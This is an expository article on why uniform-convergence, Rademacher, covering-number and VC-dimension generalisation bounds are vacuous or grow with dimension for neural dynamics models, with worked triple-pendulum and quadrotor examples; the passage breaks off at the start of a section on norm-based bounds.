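# Generalisation bounds for learned neural dynamics models: why uniform-convergence and Rademacher guarantees are vacuous or grow with dimension

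## What is a learned dynamics model, and what would a guarantee about it say?

A learned dynamics model is a neural network that predicts a system's state one time step ahead from its current state and the action a controller takes. The state is a list of numbers describing the system at one moment. Engineers fit the network to recordings of the system, or of a simulator, and then use its predictions to choose actions. It is also called a transition model or, when it predicts in a learned representation instead of in measured quantities, a world model.

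Statistical learning theory tries to guarantee, from the training data alone, an upper limit on a trained model's error on new data. Its classical guarantees are correct theorems, but for neural networks the limits they give tend to exceed the largest error the network could make.

### States, actions and one-step prediction

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, by its position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. It represents orientation as a three-by-three rotation matrix, so the state has 18 numbers. The action has four, one force per motor. A transition function $f$ maps the state $x_t$ and the action $a_t$ to the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$. A recorded triple $(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$ is a transition, and a run of consecutive transitions is a trajectory.

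Nobody can write down $f$ exactly. Textbook mechanics gets the rigid body right, but drag, wind and motor delay are hard to model, and a new propeller or an extra payload changes the answer. So engineers replace $f$ with a network $h_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and look for the weights with the smallest average one-step error over $N$ recorded transitions:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_{i+1} - h_\theta(x_i, a_i)\rVert^2 .$$

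Learning a dynamics model from data is an older idea than neural networks. Control engineers call it system identification, and for a linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t + \text{noise}$ it means estimating the matrices $A$ and $B$ by least squares, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

To predict more than one step ahead, a controller repeatedly feeds the network's prediction back in as the next input, producing a sequence of predictions called a rollout. In model predictive control, the controller compares rollouts for many candidate action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. Model-based reinforcement learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on rollouts in place of the real system.

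Researchers in robotics, control and model-based reinforcement learning use neural dynamics models in place of trial and error on real hardware, which is slow and expensive and can damage the equipment. They want guarantees on these models because an error in the model can lead to a wrong action on the machine. Yet most planning methods that use neural dynamics have no formal safety guarantee, according to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026).

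### A triple pendulum to compute with

A small experiment provides numbers that make the bounds easier to judge. *Structural Risk Minimization for Learning Nonlinear Dynamics* (Stamouli, Chatzipantazis and Pappas, 2023) simulates a triple pendulum, which is three identical pendulums joined in a chain. Its state has 6 variables: three angles and three angular velocities. No motor drives the pendulum, so there are no actions and the network's only input is the state.

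They drew 150 starting states independently at random and recorded 5 steps of 0.05 seconds from each. That gives 750 transitions but only 150 independent samples, because the motion is deterministic and the starting state determines the rest of the trajectory. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of trajectories, 150.

By a rough estimate, the Euclidean norm of the state vector is at most 4. Stamouli and colleagues therefore clip the network's output by shrinking any predicted vector with a larger norm to norm 4. Their loss on one step is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and true next states. Two points in a ball of radius 4 are at most 8 apart, so any network's loss is at most $C = 8$. With squared distance, $C$ would be 64.

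### Training loss, expected loss and the gap

Write $Z_i(f)$ for the loss of a network $f$ on trajectory $i$, averaged over its 5 steps. The training loss is the average over the recorded trajectories,

$$\hat L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i(f),$$

and the expected loss $L(f)$ is the average over every trajectory that the random draw of starting states could produce. Anyone can compute the training loss. Nobody can compute the expected loss, because it depends on a distribution known only through samples. The generalisation gap is the difference $L(f) - \hat L(f)$, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit on it that holds with high probability.

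The expected loss here is the error of a single step taken from a true state, averaged over the states that the data-collection process tends to visit. A guarantee on this loss does not by itself cover rollouts, where only the first input is a true state and every later input contains accumulated error. The usual argument for extending a one-step error bound to $K$ steps, set out in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), assumes a limit on the error at every state in the region the rollout passes through. A bound on the average error does not provide this limit. For example, an expected loss of 0.03 is compatible with a loss of 3 on one state in a hundred and zero on the rest, and a rollout may well reach one of the high-loss states. Minimising the error of whole rollouts directly would be closer to what a planner needs, but it is computationally hard, and so, according to *Statistical Efficiency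 of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), people much more often minimise the one-step error and apply the model repeatedly.

A bound on a model's expected loss does not by itself guarantee that a controller built on the model will perform well. A planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted rollout looks best, and a rollout can look best because the model is wrong about it. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* cites observations of this in model-based reinforcement learning, where controllers exploit the model's compounding errors. A controller also changes which states occur. It may steer the drone into regions that the pilots who recorded the data avoided, where the expected loss no longer describes the model's errors because it is an average over the states in the recorded data.

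### Why a bound for one network does not cover the trained one

Suppose someone fixes a network $f$ before anybody records a single trajectory. Then $Z_1(f), \dots, Z_n(f)$ are independent random numbers between 0 and $C$, and their mean is $L(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, limits how far the average can fall below the mean:

$$\Pr\big[\,L(f) - \hat L(f) \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{C^2}\right).$$

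Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For the pendulum, with $C = 8$, $n = 150$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 0.80. The formula does not include the size of the network.

The argument does not apply to the trained network, because training picks the network using the same 150 trajectories that the average runs over. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. Every poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye by luck. With enough poor archers, one of them will almost certainly do so, and the selectors will send that one.

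Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains more precisely the error of applying Hoeffding's inequality to a trained network. For each fixed network there is a set of unlucky datasets, on which its training loss is misleadingly low. Hoeffding's inequality makes each of these sets improbable, but it does not determine which datasets belong to which set. It therefore does not rule out the worst case, in which every dataset is unlucky for the network that training returns on it.

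An example from Seldin shows how far training error can fall below expected error. There are $2n$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees $n$ students drawn at random and can choose any of the $2^{2n}$ ways to assign "even" or "odd" to the ID numbers. Some rule fits the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. On the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total, that rule does no better than chance on average, so its expected error is at least one quarter. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the $2^{2n}$ rules when the rule is fixed in advance, but it does not apply directly to a rule chosen to fit the sample.

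### The price of choosing: the union bound

The classical repair is to demand that no network among the candidates be misleading. The set of candidates, meaning all the functions the learning procedure could return, is the hypothesis class. Suppose for now that the class is finite, with $M$ members chosen before anyone sees the data. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Apply it to the $M$ events "this network's expected loss exceeds its training loss by $\varepsilon$ or more":

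$$\Pr\big[\,\text{some } f \text{ in the class has } L(f) - \hat L(f) \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le M\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{C^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ as before gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $f$ in the class at once,

$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The inequality holds for all the candidates simultaneously, so it holds for whichever one training returns, regardless of the training method. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) states a more general version in which some candidates get a larger share of $\delta$ than others; equal shares give the formula above.

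Having $M$ candidates instead of one introduces the term $\ln M$, which grows slowly with $M$. On the pendulum, the penalty rises from 0.80 with one candidate to about 1.45 with a thousand and about 1.89 with a million. This slow growth is why learning from data works when the number of candidates is modest.

Reinforcement learning theorists apply the same device directly to dynamics models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) states a standard lemma for a finite set $\mathfrak{M}$ of candidate transition models that includes the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model that gives the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$ the highest likelihood has an average squared total-variation distance from the true model of at most $2\ln(|\mathfrak{M}|/\delta)/|\mathcal{D}|$. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities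 that two distributions give to the same event.) As before, the bound grows with the logarithm of the class size and covers only one-step error, averaged over the recorded states and actions.

A guarantee of this kind, in which one statement covers the whole class, is a uniform convergence bound. Formally, $\varepsilon(n,\delta)$ is a uniform convergence bound for a class $\mathcal{F}$ if

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}:\; L(f) - \hat L(f) \le \varepsilon(n,\delta)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

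In a uniform bound, "for all $f$" is inside the probability, so on most datasets the bound holds for every network in the class at once. This is stronger than applying Hoeffding's inequality to each fixed network, where "for all $f$" is outside the probability and the datasets on which the bound fails can differ from one network to the next. The uniform bound must therefore cover the worst network in the class, even if no training run would ever return it.

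### Vacuous and dimension-dependent

A bound is vacuous when it is at or above the largest value the loss can take. In classification the loss is usually the error rate, which cannot exceed 1. Nagarajan gives the textbook example of a bound of order $\sqrt{p/m}$ on the generalisation gap of a network with $p$ parameters and $m$ training examples. This bound reaches 1 once $p = m$.

Regression, which includes learning a dynamics model, has no such universal ceiling. A bound must instead be compared with $C$, which depends on the units and the loss and is 8 here, so a bound of 9 on the pendulum is vacuous. A bound of 5 would not be vacuous, but it would be of little use because the best of the trained networks have an expected loss of about 0.03.

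How much it matters that a bound is vacuous depends on the bound's purpose. Nagarajan distinguishes explaining generalisation from predicting it. A very large bound can still help explain generalisation if it rises and falls with the actual generalisation gap, but an engineer deciding whether a drone may fly near people needs the bound itself to be small.

The finite-class formula already shows how a bound becomes vacuous. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, commonly 32, so it can represent at most $2^{32p}$ different networks with $p$ weights. Each weight then adds $32 \ln 2 \approx 22$ to $\ln M$. The formula therefore applies to networks as computers store them, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, rightly calls a finite class an unrealistic picture of a network with real-valued weights.

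The simplest dynamics model, a linear map from the 6 state variables to their 6 next values, has 36 weights. Its penalty is $8\sqrt{(798.5 + 3.0)/300}$, or about 13.1, well above the ceiling of 8. With 150 trajectories, the formula gives a non-vacuous bound for at most 13 weights. Reducing the 36-weight map's penalty to 0.80, the penalty for a single fixed network, would take about 40,000 trajectories.

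The same calculation gives a dimension-dependent bound, meaning one that grows with the number of parameters, the dimension of the state, or both. A linear map on $d$ state variables has $d^2$ weights, so the penalty grows in proportion to $d$. A pendulum chain with 12 state variables would roughly double the penalty, to about 26, even if the problem were no harder in any other way.

Part of the looseness comes from how the union bound counts networks. Two networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight make practically the same predictions, so a dataset that makes one look better than it is does the same for the other. The union bound still adds a separate failure probability for each. Seldin points out that the richness of the candidate set is what matters, and that the number of candidates overstates it when many are alike. The two standard ways to correct for this are covering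 numbers, which count a group of nearly identical networks once, and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise.

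## How do covering numbers tie a guarantee to parameter count and state dimension?

Rademacher complexity directly limits the largest generalisation gap in the class, without needing a list of networks. Nobody can compute it exactly for neural networks, so theorists bound it with covering numbers, which bring the number of parameters into the guarantee.

### Matching random signs

Toss a fair coin for each of the $n$ recorded trajectories and write $\sigma_i = +1$ for heads and $\sigma_i = -1$ for tails. For one network $f$, the average of $\sigma_i Z_i(f)$ is large when the loss happens to be high on the trajectories marked plus and low on those marked minus. Search the class $\mathcal{F}$ for the network with the largest average, then take the mean over all coin tosses:

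$$\hat R(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i Z_i(f)\Big].$$

$\sup$ is the largest value over the class, and $\hat R(\mathcal{F})$ is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses. It is called empirical because it depends on the observed trajectories.

If the class holds a single network, the complexity is zero because the signs cancel on average. Now suppose the class is so rich that, for every pattern of signs, some network has the maximum loss $C$ on the trajectories with a plus sign and zero loss on the rest. On average, half the signs are plus, so the complexity is $C/2$.

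The argument that connects this quantity to the generalisation gap is symmetrisation. It takes three steps.

1. Imagine a second set of $n$ trajectories from the same distribution, with losses $Z_i'(f)$. Nobody has to record this "ghost sample"; it exists only in the proof. The expected loss $L(f)$ is the mean of the ghost sample's average loss, so the largest gap in the class is, on average, no bigger than the largest difference between the two samples' average losses.
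2. Trajectory $i$ and its ghost are independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping them leaves every expected value unchanged but flips the sign of $Z_i'(f) - Z_i(f)$. A coin toss can therefore decide each swap, which puts a random sign in front of each difference.
3. Split the sum into its ghost half and its real half. Each half contributes one Rademacher complexity.

Written out,

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f}\big[L(f)-\hat L(f)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\big(Z_i'(f)-Z_i(f)\big) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat R(\mathcal{F}).$$

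Replacing one trajectory changes the largest gap by at most $C/n$, so on any particular dataset the gap is rarely far from its mean. The resulting guarantee is standard, and Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, states it for losses between 0 and 1. Scaled to a ceiling of $C$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in the class:

$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + 2\hat R(\mathcal{F}) + 3C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

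For the very rich class, the middle term is $2 \times C/2 = C$, so the bound is vacuous. On the triple pendulum, with 150 trajectories and a ceiling of 8, the last term alone is about 2.7. This exceeds the 0.80 for a single fixed network mainly because of the factor 3, which comes from estimating the complexity from the same trajectories.

This route loses little if the aim is a guarantee for the whole class. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, give a lower bound on the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over the class. For losses between 0 and 1, and with an absolute value inside the definition of Rademacher complexity, the expected value of this gap is at least half the Rademacher complexity minus $\sqrt{\ln 2/(2n)}$. A class with a large Rademacher complexity therefore contains, on a typical dataset, a network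 whose training loss is far from its expected loss. A better proof cannot change this, so a small bound for the whole class requires a smaller class.

### Counting networks up to a tolerance

An $\varepsilon$-covering of a function class is a set of functions such that every function in the class lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. The distance between two functions could be, for example, the largest difference between their predictions over all inputs. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-covering.

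A covering makes the finite-class argument work for infinitely many networks. Apply the union bound to the $N(\varepsilon)$ functions on the list. Any other network's loss differs from that of its nearest listed neighbour by at most $\varepsilon$ on every trajectory, so both its training loss and its expected loss are within $\varepsilon$ of the neighbour's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in the class,

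$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + 2\varepsilon + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The usual way to find $N(\varepsilon)$ for a neural network is to round the weights to a grid. Ou and Bölcskei (2024) do this with explicit constants in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*. (A ReLU network is one whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.) The networks considered here have $D$ layers of weights, at most $H$ units per layer, and $p$ weights in all. Every weight is between $-B$ and $B$, with $B \ge 1$, and inputs are between 0 and 1.

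First they ask how far rounding can move the output. If no weight moves by more than $s$, the output moves by at most $D(H+1)^D B^{D-1}s$. Each unit adds up as many as $H+1$ slightly wrong terms, and every later layer multiplies the error it receives. Next, choose $s$ so that this movement equals $\varepsilon$. Each weight then has roughly $2B/s$ possible values, and the grid contains about $(2B/s)^p$ networks. Taking logarithms,

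$$\ln N(\varepsilon) \;\lesssim\; p\,\Big[\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\!\big(2D(H+1)^D B^D\big)\Big].$$

The number of parameters multiplies a logarithm that contains the tolerance, the width and the size of the weights, because the grid has one dimension per weight.

In the pendulum example, allowing a tolerance lowers the penalty only slightly. The best network that Stamouli and colleagues trained has two layers of weights and 65 hidden units, or about 860 weights, each constrained to lie between $-12$ and $12$. If the inputs are rescaled to the unit range, the constant in front of $s$ is $2 \times 66^2 \times 12$, or about 105,000, so the grid spacing must be about one millionth to keep each output coordinate within 0.1. Each weight then adds about 17 to the logarithm, compared with 22 when counting every network that a computer can store in 32 bits per weight. The penalty falls from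 about 64 to about 56, still far above the ceiling of 8.

The grid counts some functions more than once, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The 65 hidden units can be reordered in $65!$ ways without changing the predictions, but removing these duplicates takes only about 209 off a logarithm of more than 14,000. For networks with width and depth of at least 60, Ou and Bölcskei prove a lower bound on $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ of the same order as the upper bound, so the log of the number of distinguishable functions really does grow that fast.

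### From covering numbers to the square root of p over n

Working at a single tolerance has a cost. The union bound allows each function on the list a fluctuation of the full size $C$, although most functions on a fine list differ only slightly from one another. Dudley's integral, named after the probabilist Richard Dudley, removes this waste by using many lists at once, from coarse to fine. It expresses each network as its neighbour on the coarsest list plus a chain of corrections. The fine lists hold many corrections, but the corrections are small and so fluctuate little. Adding up the contributions gives

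$$\hat R(\mathcal{F}) \le \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{C}\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\;d\varepsilon .$$

Put in the simplest form of the covering number, $\ln N(\varepsilon) = p\ln(C/\varepsilon)$. The integral then equals $C\sqrt p$ times $\sqrt\pi/2$, or about 0.89. Doubling the complexity, as symmetrisation requires, gives a gap of at most about $21\,C\sqrt{p/n}$. The terms for depth and width, left out here, would put a further factor of about $D\ln(HB)$ under the square root. People usually quote only the order,

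$$\text{gap} \;\sim\; C\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} .$$

The bound is vacuous for the pendulum network even with the constant set to one, which is generous. With 860 weights and 150 independent trajectories, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is about 2.4, so the bound is 2.4 times the ceiling, or about 19. Even if all 750 recorded transitions were independent, which they are not, the bound would still be 1.07 times the ceiling. Reducing the bound on the gap to 0.03, about the size of the network's actual expected loss, would require some 60 million trajectories.

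The bound does not improve for larger projects if parameters grow along with data. With ten million parameters and a million independent samples, the bound is about 3.2 times the ceiling. Ten million samples would bring it down to the ceiling, and a billion would bring it to a tenth of the ceiling.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy already noted in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that 72 hidden units in a fully connected first layer are enough to make parameter-count bounds vacuous on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so such a layer has about 56,000 weights, roughly one per training image.

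### VC dimension and pseudo-dimension

An older way of measuring a class gives nearly the same result, along with lower bounds that show when that result cannot be improved. It starts with classifiers that output one of two labels. After symmetrisation, only the labels on the two samples matter, so we can count classifiers that agree on those points as one.

A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some member of the class produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size $k$ of the largest set the class can shatter. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ points, but by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension $k$ can produce at most $(en/k)^k$ of them once $n$ exceeds $k$. An infinite class can therefore be treated as a finite one, with the logarithm of its size at most $k\ln(en/k)$. This bounds the generalisation gap by a term of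 order $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Dynamics models output numbers instead of labels, so the pseudo-dimension takes the place of the VC dimension. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class follows the pattern. For neural networks of a fixed architecture with one output, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension of the network's sign.

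Neither quantity has to match the number of parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of the classifiers $\operatorname{sgn}(\sin(ax))$, which have one parameter, $a$, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can produce any pattern of signs on suitably chosen points. For ReLU networks, though, the VC dimension is closely related to the number of parameters. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a network with $p$ parameters and $D$ layers lies between constant multiples of $pD\ln(p/D)$ and $pD\ln p$. Depth multiplies the parameter count here, as it did in the covering number.

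The proof of the lower bound shows how a network can memorise more labels than it has weights. In its construction, the binary digits of a single weight encode the labels for a group of inputs. The first layer selects the weight for the input's group, and later layers extract its digits one block at a time. Networks of this form shatter a very large set of points, but training on recordings of a pendulum seems very unlikely to produce one.

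For classification, the square-root rate is also the best possible for a guarantee that holds for all data distributions. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin recount that for every learning method there is some distribution on which the method's error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

### A faster rate for squared loss

Under extra conditions the error falls like $p/n$ instead of $\sqrt{p/n}$. For example, suppose there are $M$ candidates, one of which makes no errors at all. A candidate that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If training returns a candidate with no mistakes on the sample, then by the union bound its true error is at most $(\ln M + \ln(1/\delta))/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The square root in the slower rate comes from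 Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for fluctuations across the whole range of the loss, but the loss of a candidate that almost never errs fluctuates very little.

For regression with squared loss, Ou and Bölcskei give a version in terms of covering numbers. The learner sees the true function's value plus random noise at $n$ random inputs. The expected squared error of the trained network is then at most a constant times

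$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\ln N(\varepsilon^2) + 1}{n},$$

which for a network with $p$ weights is about $p/n$, up to logarithms. The constant grows with the noise and with the range of the functions. The samples must be independent, and so must the noise, which is Gaussian. Some function in the class has to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. And training has to come within $\varepsilon^2$ of the lowest training loss that any network in the class can reach. That last condition is awkward, because finding the minimum for a neural network is computationally hard in the worst case.

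Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin trace such fast rates to a more general requirement called the Bernstein property, which holds when the variance of a function's excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. With squared loss, the property holds if the class contains a perfect predictor, contains the function that gives the true average outcome for each input, or is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Networks of a fixed width do not form a convex class, since averaging two networks with 65 hidden units generally takes 130. The fast rate for a learned dynamics model therefore depends on assuming that the class contains the true dynamics, or something very close to them.

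The fast rate of $p/n$ does not help in the examples above, because $p/n$ is larger than its square root when there are more parameters than samples. It is 5.7 instead of 2.4 for the pendulum, and 10 instead of 3.2 for the larger network. Even with plentiful data, the fast rate does not improve the order of the pendulum's bound. An expected squared error of $C^2p/n$ means a typical error of $C\sqrt{p/n}$, which the slow rate already gave for the unsquared distance that Stamouli and colleagues use. The fast rate improves the order only for squared error, where the slow rate gives $C^2\sqrt{p/n}$.

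### Predicting a vector

So far the state dimension has entered only through $p$. In the pendulum network, each additional state variable adds 132 weights, half at the input and half at the output, so $\sqrt{p/n}$ grows roughly like the square root of the dimension when the width is fixed.

Many bounds make the dependence worse. The available estimates of Rademacher complexity are mostly for functions with a single output, including those that replace the number of weights with their size, while a dynamics model predicts all $d$ state variables together. To use those estimates, one has to strip off the loss and then split the vector into coordinates. Maurer proved the inequality that strips off the loss. If the loss at sample $i$ is a function $h_i$ of the predicted vector with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, then

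$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f}\sum_{i} \sigma_i\, h_i\big(f(x_i)\big) \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\Lambda\;\mathbb{E}\sup_{f}\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_{ik}\, f_k(x_i),$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th output coordinate and every coordinate has its own random sign. For the Euclidean distance, $\Lambda = 1$. Searching for the best network separately in each coordinate can only increase the right-hand side, so it is at most the sum of $d$ one-coordinate complexities.

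Stamouli and colleagues use a bound of this form for the pendulum. Their penalty is $2\sqrt2$ times a sum over six coordinates, so if the coordinates are equally complex, it is about 17 times the complexity of one. The drone's state has 18 numbers, which would give a factor of about 51.

Maurer notes that the sum over coordinates is loose in many cases but cannot be improved for product classes, where the function for each coordinate can be chosen independently of the others. Six separate networks, one per state variable, would form such a class, but the pendulum network does not because its six outputs share a hidden layer. Splitting the coordinates ignores that sharing.

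Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, reduced the factor multiplying the complexity of the worst coordinate from $d$ to about $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. Their result applies to losses that are Lipschitz in the maximum norm, meaning that the loss changes by at most a constant times the largest change in any one coordinate. A loss that measures the worst coordinate error gets the full reduction. The Euclidean distance does not, because its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is $\sqrt d$, which brings the total factor back to about $d$.

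### When all one knows is that the dynamics are Lipschitz

A network's parameter count does not establish whether any network of that size is close to the true dynamics. An alternative is to assume that the system's transition function is Lipschitz, so that nearby states lead to nearby next states. This assumption is weak and plausible, but it moves the dimension from a factor in front of the logarithm into an exponent.

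Rescale the $d$ input variables to lie between 0 and 1, and let the Lipschitz constant be 1. Cut the cube of possible inputs into cells of side $\varepsilon$. There are $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ of them. Within a cell the function barely changes, and from one cell to the next it can go up a step, go down a step or stay level. With a few choices per cell, the number of distinguishable functions is exponential in the number of cells, so

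$$\ln N(\varepsilon) \sim \Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{d}.$$

For squared loss, the best achievable error comes from balancing the squared tolerance $\varepsilon^2$ against $\ln N(\varepsilon)/n$. The two are equal when $\varepsilon^{d+2} = 1/n$, which gives an error of

$$\varepsilon \sim n^{-1/(2+d)} .$$

For Lipschitz functions of one variable, the squared error falls like $n^{-2/3}$ with $n$ samples. Ou and Bölcskei show that least squares over ReLU networks of fixed width reaches this rate, provided the depth grows like $n^{1/6}$, and no method can do better over all Lipschitz functions. Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni (2022), in *Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics*, consider suitably stable dynamical systems and classes whose log-covering number grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^q$. From one trajectory of length $T$ they obtain an error of order $T^{-1/(2+q)}$ for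 $q$ between 0 and 2. A Lipschitz class with $d$ inputs has $q = d$, so with one input the squared error again falls like $T^{-2/3}$.

With constants again set to one, an error of 0.1 requires $10^{d+2}$ samples. Without noise, the learner can copy the nearest recorded transition, and roughly $10^d$ samples are enough, one per cell of side 0.1.

| Input variables | Samples for an error of 0.1, with noise | Without noise |
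|---|---|---|
| 6 (the triple pendulum) | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |
| 10 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 22 (the drone's state and action) | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ |

Because of the curse of dimension, halving the error with six variables and noise takes 256 times as much data. More computing power or a better network does not reduce this requirement, because it applies to every learning method that has to work for all Lipschitz functions.

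The drone's row is too pessimistic because nine of its 18 state numbers form a rotation matrix, which has only three degrees of freedom. The states therefore lie on a 12-dimensional surface inside the 18-dimensional space. Adding the four actions gives a relevant dimension of 16, which still requires $10^{18}$ samples.

Assuming more than Lipschitz continuity lowers the exponent. Recent work still derives rates from covering numbers. *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (Wang and Tyagi, 2026) studies systems that jump at random among several modes, each with its own dynamics. It expresses the prediction error in terms of the log-covering number of the function class and derives rates for linear functions and for Hölder classes, which are defined by their degree of smoothness. The effective amount of data for a mode is the length of the trajectory times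 the probability of observing that mode, so a mode that occupies 1 per cent of the time needs a recording 100 times as long to provide the same amount of data.

With 150 samples and six variables, the noise-free rate gives an error of about 0.43 on the unit scale for the worst Lipschitz function. The trained network's error on the pendulum is below 1 per cent of the state's range. The pendulum is far from the worst case because it hardly moves in 0.05 seconds, and the map from one state to the next is much smoother than the Lipschitz assumption requires.

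### Why a worst-case count takes no account of the data or the training

The parameter count $p$ and the VC dimension do not depend on what the recordings contain, and the VC dimension is determined by the worst-case set of inputs. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the standard proof counts every labelling the architecture could produce, regardless of whether it is likely on natural data or whether gradient-based training would reach it.

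The empirical Rademacher complexity does depend on the recorded trajectories, but an experiment that Dziugaite and Roy describe shows that this is not enough to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks with millions of parameters on two standard image collections and reached almost zero training error, with good accuracy on new images. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained again, the training error still fell to almost zero, with only a little more computation.

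A network that fits random training labels cannot beat chance on new images, so its generalisation gap is as large as it can be. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the images has the same value for random and real labels. To be correct for the random labels it must allow for the largest possible gap, so it is vacuous for the real labels too. For a dynamics model, the equivalent is to shuffle the recorded next states among the transitions. If the network is large enough to fit the shuffled data, no bound of this kind can give a useful guarantee for the model trained on the real data.

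However, a model class that can fit noise need not do so. Wilson illustrates this with a high-degree polynomial, fitted with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. When the points lie along a straight line, the method returns a straight line, because higher-degree terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. When the data are complicated, it uses those terms. The set of polynomials it could return is enormous in both cases. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity measure that set, but they do not account for the order of preference among its members, which keeps the fit simple.

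Training a network may involve a similar preference. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and stops when the training loss is low, often before the weights have moved far. A network whose weights stayed small has the same parameter count as one whose weights grew a thousandfold, but the small-weight network's outputs can change only gradually as the input changes.

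## Can the size of the weights replace their number?

A norm-based bound measures a class of networks by how large their weights may be, so the number of weights drops out or appears only inside a logarithm. Such a bound can also distinguish a network trained on real data from one that memorised shuffled data, which a parameter count cannot do. For dynamics models, though, the bounds are still far too large. The one Stamouli and colleagues computed for the triple pendulum was about ten times the largest possible loss.

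### Limiting length instead of number

The simplest case is a predictor that returns a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x$. Suppose the weight vector $w$ has length at most $\mu$ and every input has length at most $b$. The Rademacher complexity of this class is

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\|\le\mu} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, w\cdot x_i \;=\; \mu\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{\mu b}{\sqrt n}.$$

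The best $w$ points along the signed sum of the inputs and has the largest norm allowed. Because the signs are random, most of that sum cancels, so $n$ vectors of length $b$ add up to a vector of length about $b\sqrt n$, regardless of the dimension and therefore of the number of weights.

A fixed limit $\mu$ on the length of the weight vector also prevents memorising when $n$ is large. To output the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, on $n$ perpendicular inputs of length $b$, the vector needs a length of at least $\sqrt n/b$. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) start from this result in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* and ask whether a guarantee for deep networks can be equally independent of size.

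### Why the layers multiply

Each layer of a network has a matrix of weights, whose size can be measured in several ways. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix that copies $d$ variables unchanged has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt d$.

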